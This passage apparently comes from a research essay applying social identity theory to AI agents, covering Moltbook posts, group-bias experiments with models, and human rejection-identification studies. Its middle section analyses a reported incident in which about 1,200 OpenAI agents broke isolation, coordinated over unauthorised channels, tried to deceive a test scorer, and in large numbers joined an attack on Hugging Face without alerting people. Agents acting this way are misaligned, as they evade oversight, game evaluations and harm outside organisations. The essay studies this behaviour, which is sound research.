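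Only 78 posts made a strong claim. The rate was 11.9 per cent in posts about law and regulation and 3.0 per cent in the comparison posts. Self-categorization theory would predict a difference like this, because a ruling about AI makes the distinction between AI and humans fit the situation. But one author wrote 46 per cent of the strong claims in the legal posts, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Cha and Kim accounted for authorship. Of the 227 authors, 201 made no strong claim and two made 44 per cent of all the strong claims.

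Human movements also rely on a few people to put the group's case into words, and Cha and Kim use the sociological term "frame entrepreneurs" for the prolific authors. But a movement needs an audience that takes up its case, and posts with strong claims drew no more comments than similar posts without them. Cha and Kim acknowledge that the prolific authors may simply have had prompts that favoured such writing. The coding is also uncertain, because a second language model confirmed only 19 of 50 claims the first had identified.

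### A group or a genre

The posts could come from an emerging group whose members see themselves as AI agents, or from separate agents writing in the same genre. Training text contains decades of stories about machines that become conscious and resent their makers. A model placed on a forum for AI agents and told to take part could continue such a story without regarding the other agents as "us".

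Low reciprocity does not distinguish between these explanations. In self-categorization theory, a person can act as a group member while alone, so agents might share an identity even if they rarely talk to each other. The absence of influence is more informative, because people who identify with a group tend to move towards its norms, and Li, Li and Zhou found no such movement in what agents wrote.

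Some agents themselves treated the posts as a genre. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post that mocks the site's "consciousness spiral" and its manifestos, and calls the agents "useful tools having an identity crisis during downtime". *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports how agents answered when asked what made their posts different. One said it was not performing for an audience, and another said many other agents were optimised for engagement. These agents set themselves apart from the rest in much the same way, and posts that do this are also a familiar type.

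The genre explanation fits the current evidence better, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could give identical agents Moltbook's instructions, then show one group the real feed, another an empty forum and a third a feed about gardening. If all three groups wrote about "we agents" equally often, contact with other agents would not be the cause. If the group shown the real feed did so more often, the researchers could remove the feed and have every agent divide points between an unfamiliar agent and a human, giving up some of its own points to do so. Agents that had only been continuing a conversation should then divide the points in the same way as agents that never saw the real feed.

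### Whether memory makes the difference

Moltbook cannot show whether stored memory strengthens group identity, because nobody varied the agents' memory. Researchers also disagree about whether the agents had memory. Li, Li and Zhou list it as a feature of Moltbook's agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had none that lasted across sessions. OpenClaw can store notes, but an agent that never wrote down its Moltbook exchanges would start each visit with no record of them. Li, Li and Zhou attribute the agents' lack of consensus to the absence of a shared social memory, but they did not test this.

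No study appears to have isolated the effect of memory. The closest is *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), in which agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a simulated space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The researchers varied how much of the past each agent could remember. Agents without memory formed stable cooperative clusters, but even a little memory sharply reduced cooperation, and with longer memories the agents scattered and defected. In their written reasoning, the agents interpreted the past more negatively as their memory grew. The study measured cooperation rather than group identification, but it gives a reason to doubt that more memory always brings agents together.

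Agents can also use memory to keep track of individual peers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), remembering peers from earlier tasks changed which ones agents consulted, but the study detected no gain in accuracy. An agent that knows which peers are useful may have less reason to rely on group labels. Similarly, Chen's stronger models followed an individual's record over the group's when the labels were hidden.

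To isolate the effect of memory, an experimenter could run agents with the same model, SOUL.md and feed for several weeks. One group would keep its notes, another would lose them after each session, and a third would receive notes from agents in a different community. All the agents would then describe themselves and divide points between members of the two communities. The experimenter would have to remove explicit statements of membership from the notes, since an agent that reads "I belong to the philosophy submolt" might only be responding to another label.

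## The Hugging Face incident: 1,200 agents and a "collective"

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to run in isolation found a way to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided work among themselves. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents influenced one another a great deal, whereas Moltbook's agents wrote about "we agents" but showed little sign of influencing one another. The press soon compared the OpenAI agents to people, as in Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*.

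METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents dealt with one another. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote before it acted. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

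### A request for help

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be attacked in the specified way. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that its models had never solved.

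OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest seem to have run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these agents therefore had the same weights, but they had separate contexts and often different tasks.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal server. It left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning.

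The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the number of the bug. Three agents that apparently shared a task went by 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Names like these show which agents share a task and also tell them apart. Some agents with the same task formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates".

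About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It distinguished itself from the first agent by choosing a different name, which METR gives as PHASEONE[big], with the second part redacted. PHASEONE10841 decided to pass on its research and sent the new agent its notes. The new agent called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor.

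PHASEONE[big] then became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

The handover looks like loyalty to a colleague, but PHASEONE10841 was only continuing its own work if it regarded its duplicate as itself. Their different names suggest that the two agents saw themselves as separate, although agents on a shared board also need different names to receive replies.

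### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed rules for sharing work, using words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". In one team, agent B was responsible for a shared file, which disappeared while B was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked at how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections, then restored the file. B thanked D when it came back.

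Sometimes the rules restrained the agents. One agent found email credentials and considered using them to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. This was a small restraint within a much larger intrusion, but it fits the view of Reicher, Spears and Postmes that group members follow the group's norms whether the norms are good or bad.

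Other agents ignored the rules or followed them in name only. One announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI quotes a complaint that some agents had "ignored our pause requests".

On 13 July, an agent confused two names and posted under the wrong one. Another agent had already pointed out that "names can be posted by anyone". Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 of them had published keys by the end of the day. Unlike the agents in the voting games, which followed false family labels, these agents noticed that a label could be wrong and found a partial remedy. A signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key, but not which model produced it. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

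Social identity theory predicts norms, but norms alone don't show that the agents identified with a group. Drivers stop at red lights without feeling loyalty to other drivers. Hundreds of agents using the same files needed a way to avoid overwriting one another's work, and the rules they adopted resemble software teams' rules, which are common in training text.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

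The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag improperly. Much of their work on the board was an attempt to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained their flags.

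Some experiments could destroy a participating agent's chance of completing its own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. One such agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the results could "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against it but that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

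EARLY[big] still had a very large budget when other agents urged it to end its run for an experiment. It eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In a similar case, the coordinating agent asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a video game term for losing a character permanently.

These words make the sacrifices sound greater than they were. Every agent would stop running at the end of its task anyway, and risked only its score. The poisoned agents thought they had little chance of a good score, so their behavior shows that agents would help others when they expected to lose little, but not how much they would give up.

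Agent 49903 was less willing to help when it thought it had more to lose. It had suggested that agents about to finish leave behind a script to tell the board how the scorer worked, and several others tried this. As its deadline approached, 49903 prepared a more ambitious version, but estimated that it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent. It deleted the script minutes before submitting its answer. Chen's agents also showed less label-based favouritism towards their group when giving meant losing points.

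### Why so many joined the attack

Of the 1,200 agents, 533 had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. Participation rose steeply from about 20 per cent after one agent showed that an early step worked.

A near-unanimous response can occur without conformity. If 500 people are locked out of a building and somebody shouts that a side door is open, most of them will go to the side door, whether or not they feel like a group. Most of the agents ran on the same model, many had impossible tasks, and they shared a false belief about the scorer. To measure the group's influence, we would need to know how many isolated agents would have joined after reading the same information in a plain document.

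The agents' written reasons were mostly about the scorer. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted task solutions or records of other runs, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

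Some agents gave the behaviour of others as a reason for their own. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is closer to the influence that self-categorization theory describes, because the peers' behaviour seems to have helped justify the attack as well as showing that it was possible.

Other agents resisted, including one quoted in *Deviant Machines* (2026) that saw what was happening on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't". Here "we" means a single agent declining to do what the others were doing. EARLY[big] also wrote "our own utility" about its own score and called the others the "team". So although Hu and colleagues used "we" to elicit group bias, the pronoun is poor evidence of group identity in these transcripts.

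### How reliable the evidence is

METR estimates that its data include slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. The agents also sent some messages elsewhere, and most transcripts have small gaps. Interpretation is probably a bigger problem than coverage. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and selection.

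GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warns that the model may have exaggerated the agents' coordination or described their reasoning too charitably. This matters particularly for claims about altruism, because an agent's description of its own action as altruistic is easy to find and quote but may not explain the action.

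OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it, so the researchers could not run it again with one factor changed. OpenAI also limited the raw reasoning they could publish to 30 excerpts, so some of the agents' statements are available only in paraphrase. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms as "extremely restrictive", though METR describes the company as forthcoming.

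### An agent with nothing to gain

Four explanations have been proposed for why the agents cooperated: they identified with the group, they exchanged favours, they had a common goal, or training had given them a habit of helping peers. All four can explain why an agent with an unsolved task and several days left would share information. They differ more clearly in what they predict about an agent that can no longer benefit:

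| Explanation | Would the agent still help? | Whom would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of favours | Only to repay past help | Agents that had helped it |
| Common goal | Only if it wanted the scorer fooled for everyone | Agents working on the scorer |
| Trained habit | Yes | Agents it could work with, or that asked for help |
| Shared identity | Yes, if it saw itself as a member | Members more than outsiders |

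Some agents helped when they could not benefit. Those that left scripts behind would have stopped running before any results arrived. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it would not see the results but that leaving the script would be altruistic. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a LessWrong post, also cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator, said that some agents helped the board after legitimately solving their own tasks.

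A commenter on *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, another LessWrong post, suggested that agents helped because they might receive help in return. The post's author agreed that this fitted some of the evidence, such as an agent's remark that the "collective may yield generic route if someone frees time". Some agents made explicit trades, including two that agreed to watch each other's files in case one crashed. But METR found that such trades made up a very small minority of the activity.

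Yamagishi's broader version, in which people help a group and expect help from someone in it, would explain much more of the sharing. It does not explain why an agent about to stop would share, unless the agent is repaying earlier help, as KAM1196A's appeal to fairness might suggest. METR also noticed no attempts to free-ride by leaving the general work to others, which a purely self-interested agent would have had good reason to try.

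Most agents could benefit from a way to fool the scorer, and this common goal let them work together without caring about one another. The reasons they gave for joining the attack fit this explanation. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* similarly argues that the agents acted as if achieving the goal was all that mattered to their grader.

But each agent's assigned goal was to complete its own task, which gave it no reason to help after it had finished. Some agents may have adopted a wider goal, since OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever would be useful to the collective. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The common goal can explain why such an agent kept working, but not why it adopted the collective's goal.

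OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and communicate with others on the same task. It believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly shared information through channels they were not supposed to use.

*Reward sacrifice* proposes a more specific cause: that training rewarded each agent for its group's total score. Suppose that five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a task. One of them can give up its chance to run an experiment that raises the chances of the other four to 20 per cent. These are the expected numbers of solved tasks:

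- without the experiment, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- with the experiment, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8

If training rewards each agent only for its own answer, it discourages the experiment, because the agent that runs it loses its chance of a reward. If each agent receives the group's total, that agent's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and training reinforces the sacrifice. More generally, with *n* agents, the sacrifice is worthwhile for the group when

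(*n* − 1) × *g* > *c*

where *g* is the average increase in each other agent's chance and *c* is the chance that the agent gives up. A model trained this way might continue to make sacrifices in ExploitGym, even though scores there were not shared.

OpenAI has not said that it used shared rewards for this model. The post points out that OpenAI had used them in earlier research, including for agents that played the video game Dota 2, where a "team spirit" setting controlled how much weight each agent gave to the team's reward. *Liquid Intelligence*, another LessWrong post, argues instead that the agents apparently served a collective without being trained to. OpenAI's account makes this doubtful, although training agents to cooperate on one task differs from training them to give up their own task for another's.

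A commenter on *Reward sacrifice* suggested a simpler explanation, that an agent may have learned to follow other agents' instructions without learning to value the group's success. Its sacrifices should then depend on instructions and pressure, not on how much it expects the group to benefit. KAM1196A fits this explanation fairly well, since it hesitated until a recruiter pressed it, but the first agents to leave scripts behind do not, because they volunteered soon after 49903 proposed the idea. Following instructions and valuing the group's success may both have played a part.

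Two attempts to reproduce parts of the incident leave the role of training uncertain. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers told agents in the prompt that they had been trained to collaborate, and the agents then asked others for help much more often. The researchers call this crude evidence about the effect of training, and the added text could also have suggested to the agents that asking for help was allowed.

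*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) used 70 agents per run, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different developer. One line in a configuration file listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, so agents do not need OpenAI's training to start using such a board. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared. Any habit those agents had of looking for others to help was too weak to make them look there.

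**Shared identity** could also explain why an agent would help after it had finished, if it saw itself as part of the collective. This is compatible with the trained-habit explanation, because training could have produced the behaviour by teaching the model to treat other agents as members of its team.

An experiment could test whether an agent's willingness to help depends on group membership. After completing its task, the agent would receive identical requests from a member of its board, an agent on a rival board and a human. If it helped all three equally, group membership would not be needed to explain its behaviour. The incident provides no such comparison, because almost everyone on the board ran on the same model and was working on the same test.

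The trained habit explains the widest range of behaviour with the fewest assumptions about the agents, and the common goal explains what most of them worked on. Favours explain some of the exchanges. Shared identity remains possible, but all of the published evidence can be explained without it.

### Could a "swarm" identity spread?

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that shared identity may have developed on the board itself. It builds on Douglas and colleagues' finding that context can change what a model identifies with and, in turn, how it behaves. An agent that read messages addressed to a "swarm" might start to see itself as part of one. It would then write similar messages, which would encourage others to do the same. An agent that identified with a swarm might also be readier to imitate others, accept their assignments and put the collective first.

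This process is plausible and resembles the way Aura's earlier replies sustained its persona. However, the post relies on a few excerpts from OpenAI's talk about the incident, and its author notes that other agents used words such as "peers" and "other agents". Calling hundreds of agents a swarm may also be just a description, as when a commuter complains about a crowd without identifying with it. The board also wasn't a typical swarm in the scientific sense, because such swarms usually have no central command and here a few coordinators assigned much of the work.

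The author suggests checking whether the agents' language became more collectivist over time and whether agents that used such language deferred more to the group. OpenAI has the messages and transcripts needed. It would matter whether the language came before the deference, because an agent that had already spent a day working for the group might call it a swarm just to describe what it was doing. A controlled test would show new agents the same board, but with "swarm" replaced by "other users" for half of them, and then ask them all to risk their tasks.

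### A group without a rival

The incident shows several things that social identity theory expects of a group. The agents had shared norms and a category for themselves and the others, and they influenced one another's decisions. Some also put the collective above their own interests, at least in what they wrote. KAM1196A reasoned, "We should obey collective", when it first agreed to its experiment.

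The incident lacks a comparison with an out-group. Humans are the obvious candidates, but the agents seem to have paid them little attention. Their attempts to mislead were mostly aimed at the supposed scorer and automated security checks. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none did so, partly because reporting the problem was not the agent's task. This is closer to indifference than to rivalry, since the agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face rather than outperform it as a group.

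Conflicts arose within the board. One agent accused another of recklessness or malice after someone overwrote a shared file despite a HOLD. But the dispute was over a resource, and no stable sides seem to have formed.

No published evidence shows that the agents cared about the status of their group or gained self-esteem from belonging to it, either. PHASEONE[big] had considerable influence, but that may have come from its large budget and its predecessor's notes rather than from status. Agents reacted to discoveries with words such as "BRILLIANT", which could express pride in the group or relief that something worked. METR did not look for comparisons with out-groups, concern about status, or self-esteem in any of its twelve systematic searches, so it may have missed them.

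The 1979 theory has little to explain here because there was no out-group, and a category that includes everyone on the board has little comparative fit. The agents may have contrasted being on the board with working alone, which could explain their excitement at finding it, but those are two situations rather than two groups.

### A memory shared by the agents

The board let agents use information from runs other than their own. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often started when an agent left itself a note outside its context and other agents found it. On the July board, PHASEONE10841's notes gave its successor hours of research that the successor had not done itself.

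Some agents also needed the board to find out what they themselves had done. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Like Chen's agents with their logs, it had to rely on a written record of its own behaviour. Others seem to have saved copies of their notes on the board in case of a reset.

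An earlier message board had disappeared shortly before the incident, when OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage. The new agents could not read the old messages, but some of them were communicating again within a day of the restart. The tendency to look for other agents had survived, presumably in the weights.

One set of agents could pass conventions to another in the same way as research notes. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted the earlier users' practice of signing messages. An agent near the end of its run could therefore contribute to a group that would outlast it, even though it would not remember belonging to it.

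## Whether mistreatment strengthens group identity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no rival group, so the incident offers no evidence about how agents react when outsiders mistreat their group. People who face prejudice often identify more strongly with the group it targets. *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans* (Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey, 1999) proposed the rejection-identification model to explain this. On this hypothesis, discrimination hurts people because it is a form of rejection, but it also draws them closer to their own group, and belonging to that group restores some of their lost well-being.

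The second step comes from social identity theory. If prejudice keeps people out of the dominant group, their own group is the best place left to find acceptance. Branscombe and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellemers in which members of low-status groups identified more with their group when they could not move up on their own. In another experiment, Jetten and colleagues led people with body piercings to expect discrimination, which made them identify more with others who had piercings.

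### A harm and a benefit at once

Branscombe and colleagues gave questionnaires to 139 African Americans. About half were taking an introductory psychology course, and the rest came from churches, a Black student union and similar organisations. The participants imagined ten setbacks and estimated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how much racial prejudice would be to blame for each. The average estimates ranged from 47 per cent for a boss's criticism of their work to 82 per cent for an estate agent who showed them homes only in Black areas. Two more questions asked whether they felt their race had already held them back. Together, the answers measured how pervasive each participant thought prejudice was.

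The researchers also measured hostility towards White people, identification with African Americans and two kinds of well-being. Personal well-being combined self-esteem with how often participants felt sad, weary or helpless. Collective well-being was how worthy and how glad they felt as members of their groups.

The hypothesis connects perceived discrimination to well-being by two paths with opposite signs:

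total effect = direct effect + (effect on identification × effect of identification on well-being)

Suppose a given rise in perceived discrimination directly lowers well-being by 0.40 but raises group identification by 0.30, and each unit of identification adds 0.50 to well-being. The indirect effect is 0.30 × 0.50 = +0.15, and the total effect is −0.40 + 0.15 = −0.25. If discrimination raised identification by 0.80 instead, the total would be zero. A researcher who measured only discrimination and well-being would then find no connection and might conclude that discrimination was harmless.

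Participants who perceived more prejudice did not score significantly lower on any single measure of well-being. When the researchers estimated both paths together, the direct effect of perceived prejudice on well-being was negative and the indirect effect, through identification, was positive, as predicted. The total effect was −0.26 on personal well-being and −0.16 on collective well-being. The direct harm must have been larger than these totals, because identification offset part of it. Participants who perceived more prejudice were also more hostile towards White people.

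Everyone answered only once, so the study cannot establish what caused what. Branscombe and colleagues tested whether identification makes people perceive more prejudice and found a path close to zero (0.06). They also tested whether unhappy people perceive more prejudice. That path was −0.24, which was not significant in a sample of 130 but is too large to dismiss. The benefit for collective well-being also comes partly from overlap between the questions, because someone strongly attached to an ethnic group will probably say they are glad to belong to their groups.

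### Tests that follow people over time

Later research supports the harm more consistently than the benefit. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being*, a meta-analysis, found lower well-being after perceived discrimination even in studies that controlled for participants' earlier well-being (r = −0.15). In experiments, leading people to see discrimination as widespread lowered their well-being (d = −0.25), but leading them to blame it for a single bad event had no significant effect. Branscombe and colleagues had expected this difference because a person can dismiss a lone bigot as an exception. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer et al., 2024) combined 73 experiments and also found immediate harm (g = −0.30).

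Some studies support the whole hypothesis. Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, followed 113 international students for two years and concluded that perceived discrimination strengthened identification, rather than the reverse. Cadiz, Santos and Tibbe (2023), in *A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy*, surveyed 891 Latino pupils in Arizona after the state ordered police to check the immigration status of people they detained. Pupils who felt more affected by the law had a stronger ethnic identity seven months later and, through it, higher self-esteem. The researchers had predicted that the law would weaken ethnic identity. But they measured later identity and self-esteem at the same time, so either could have raised the other.

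Other studies found that identity also affects perceived discrimination. *Directionality between Ethnic Identity and Discrimination* found that young Latinos who perceived more discrimination later explored their ethnic identity more, and that those with a stronger sense of belonging later perceived more discrimination, possibly because they had become better at recognising it.

In a German study of 1,016 ethnic minority students, *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents' Acculturation Profiles of Identification*, those who reported more discrimination were less likely to start out with a weak or moderate ethnic identity. A single survey would therefore have seemed to support the idea that mistreatment strengthens group identity, but discrimination did not predict whose identity changed over the next three years.

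Discrimination by peers can instead weaken group identity. *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination* (Karataş, Vietze and colleagues, 2026) followed 280 ethnic minority adolescents in Italy. Those who perceived more discrimination from peers went on to feel worse about their own ethnic group, and those who felt worse about their group went on to perceive more discrimination. Ethnic pride also fell after discrimination by peers in *Longitudinal links between maternal cultural socialization, peer ethnic-racial discrimination, and ethnic-racial pride*, a study of 674 Mexican American young people.

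The results may differ because the Arizona law threatened a whole community, whereas a classmate's insult targets one person. Cadiz and colleagues describe a study by Armenta and Hunt in which discrimination against the group was associated with stronger ethnic identity and higher self-esteem, while personal discrimination was associated with lower levels of both. Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues found the same contrast in self-esteem among African immigrants and among women, and suggest that people feel less alone when they see others face the same treatment. Mistreatment therefore seems most likely to strengthen group identity when its victims see it as shared.

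### What a language model could use instead

The hypothesis makes four demands on the victim of mistreatment, and a language model can meet some of them better than others:

| Requirement | Possible substitute in a model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A record of repeated unfair treatment | A log, stored notes or a shared message board | Without a record in its context, a new instance knows nothing of the treatment |
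| A belief that group membership was the reason | Group labels in the log, and accounts of prejudice in the training text | The model may repeat a familiar explanation without weighing others |
| A well-being to protect | Ratings of mood | Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a feeling lies behind them |
| Time for identification to grow | A longer log, or further training | Reading a longer log does not change the weights |

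A shared board could show an agent that all the other Blues had also lost points. That agent would have better grounds for blaming prejudice than one with only a private log of its own losses.

Well-being is the hardest of the hypothesis's requirements to replace. If nothing feels better or worse to the model, perceived mistreatment could still make it favour its group, but the favouritism would have no well-being to protect, so only part of the hypothesis would apply.

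### Agents whose group is under attack

Chen tested the effect of persecution on the same societies of agents that had divided points between arbitrary groups. After ten real rounds, Chen added five invented rounds to each agent's log. In one version, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group, while in a control version the rounds were neutral. Each agent went through every version from the same starting point, which would be impossible with people. The agents then divided points at a loss to themselves, reported their mood and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group.

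Across 15 OpenAI models, persecution by the other group had no general effect on favouritism. When persecuted, GPT-4o favoured its own group by 2.4 points more, while GPT-5.1 did so by 2.0 points less. Social identity theory would have predicted a rise in most models. A few, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, could hardly show a rise because nearly everything they gave away already went to their own group.

GPT-6 Astra's reported identification with its group rose by 4.5 points under persecution, and rose more when the persecution was more severe, which is consistent with the rejection-identification hypothesis. But when allocating points, Astra still split them evenly between members of its own group that it had never met and strangers from the other group. Chen concludes that Astra was reacting against its persecutors and had not become attached to its group as a category.

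Chen's measure of identification makes this explanation more likely. The score is the agent's rating of its own group minus its rating of the other group. An agent that rates both at 5 scores 0. If persecution lowers only its rating of the persecutors, from 5 to 1, the score rises to 4 even though the agent rates its own group no higher than before. Branscombe and colleagues measured identification and hostility separately, so they could tell these changes apart.

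### Paying to leave

When there were only two groups, almost no agent said it would leave its own, since that meant joining its persecutors. Chen then added a neutral third group. About 90 per cent of the GPT-4.1-mini agents said they would leave, but none of the GPT-4.1 or Astra agents did.

The agents' choices changed when Chen let them actually switch groups by giving up 3 of their 10 points. Under persecution by another group, every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Astra left, as did 30 to 72 per cent of those running on o3, o4-mini and the flagship models of the GPT-5 series. Most went to the neutral group. In the control version, none of the agents running on 13 of the 15 models left, so the offer alone does not explain the departures.

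Tajfel and Turner expected people to leave a disadvantaged group when they could join another, and to stand by it when they could not. The agents' behaviour matched the first part of this prediction but fit the second less well. When there were only two groups, the agents had no acceptable alternative to join, yet they showed no general rise in favouritism.

The experiment did not test collective challenge, the other response that the theory predicts from people who cannot leave. The agents could divide points, move or express an opinion, but they could not organise against the other group, for example by joining a boycott.

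### When its own group turns on an agent

Betrayal had a much more consistent effect. In another version of the log, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. Reported identification fell by 3 to 9 points and became negative in all 15 models. In 12 of them, the agents also gave much less to members of their group who had not targeted them. They mostly kept the points rather than giving them to another group. Identification was still negative after three neutral rounds.

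Chen then compared four ways of responding to the betrayal. The table shows reported identification just after the betrayal and fifteen rounds later:

| | Nothing | The culprits apologise | The culprits return the points | The rest of the group reprimands them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.5 → −2.1 | −2.2 → −0.9 | −2.2 → −0.9 | −2.3 → +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.5 → −1.3 | −1.3 → −0.1 | −1.3 → +0.3 | −1.2 → +1.6 |
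| GPT-6 Astra | −3.9 → −3.2 | −3.9 → −2.1 | −3.9 → −2.0 | −3.9 → −0.9 |

A public reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models. Terra's allocations recovered in the same order. Its favouritism towards its own group ended at 2.3 points after no response and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the culprits almost nothing, regardless of what had happened since.

Chen interprets this as conformity, in which the agent learns its group's norm from the reprimand. But a reprimand is also evidence about how the other members will behave. They had gone along with the betrayal, and an apology from the two culprits does not show that anyone else has changed. An agent that only wanted to know whom it could trust would therefore respond to the reprimand in the same way.

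### Pride, shame and a richer group

An agent that cares about its group's standing should react when one member brings the group credit or disgrace. Chen had one member of the agent's group win a tournament, grow rich, lose everything or get caught cheating. Good news raised reported pride in 8 of the 15 models, although several others were already at the top of the scale. A cheating scandal lowered reported pride in all 15, and in 14 of them nearly every agent gave up a point to disavow the cheat publicly.

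This resembles the shame people feel when a member of their group misbehaves, and it appeared in the agents' payments as well as their words. A model might also pay because it has learned that one should condemn cheating. But payment also depended on how the other members reacted. When they condemned the cheat, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that paid fell from 100 to 67 per cent, perhaps because the group had already expressed disapproval. When they excused the cheat, it fell to 44 per cent, and reported identification dropped further in most models.

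Pride and shame had little effect on how the agents treated the rest of their group. In 14 models, the points given to uninvolved members changed by less than one. The agents also did not show the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a wrongdoer from their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same. GPT-4.1, o3 and several smaller models gave the cheat from their own group between 1 and 4.3 points more than an equivalent outsider.

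In another experiment, Chen created a rich, a middling and a poor group and offered every agent a free move to another group. Of the 15 models, eight accepted none of their offers and six accepted at most 10 per cent. Agents in the poor group moved no more than 8 per cent of the time. They usually said they stayed because their fellow members had treated them well.

This may not contradict social identity theory's prediction that free movement encourages individual mobility, because agents who joined the rich group brought their own wealth and gained no more. They gained only a higher-ranking label, which might not tempt many people either. Together with the departures under persecution, the results suggest that agents leave more because of how others treat them than because of their group's rank.

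An invitation from the richest other group had more influence, but only on some models. It led every agent running on GPT-4o-mini and 93 per cent of those on GPT-4o to leave their group, but at most 3 per cent of those on six other OpenAI models and 2 per cent on the three Claude models.

Chen also gave every agent a log in which it had changed groups, whether or not it had accepted the offer. In 14 of the 15 models, the agents then favoured strangers from the new group over those from the old one. Terra's agents did so by 9.8 points, although most of them still said they preferred their old group. Most people who had switched football clubs only on paper, and still called the old club theirs, would not treat its fans as outsiders by their next decision.

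### Reproducing the pattern or describing it

Chen's agents may have learned from stories of insult and betrayal to respond as people do, or they may only have described how a character in their position would feel.

The departures and disavowals that lost agents points favour the first view, because the agents could have kept those points. The agents' behaviour also differed from well-known findings in social psychology. An agent repeating those findings would have judged the cheat from its own group harshly and perhaps moved to the richer group.

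However, a model can imitate stories as well as textbooks, and a story about a poor man who refuses to desert his friends for a rich club is at least as familiar as the theory of individual mobility. The points also have no use outside the game, so spending three of them is only weak evidence that the agent had something at stake.

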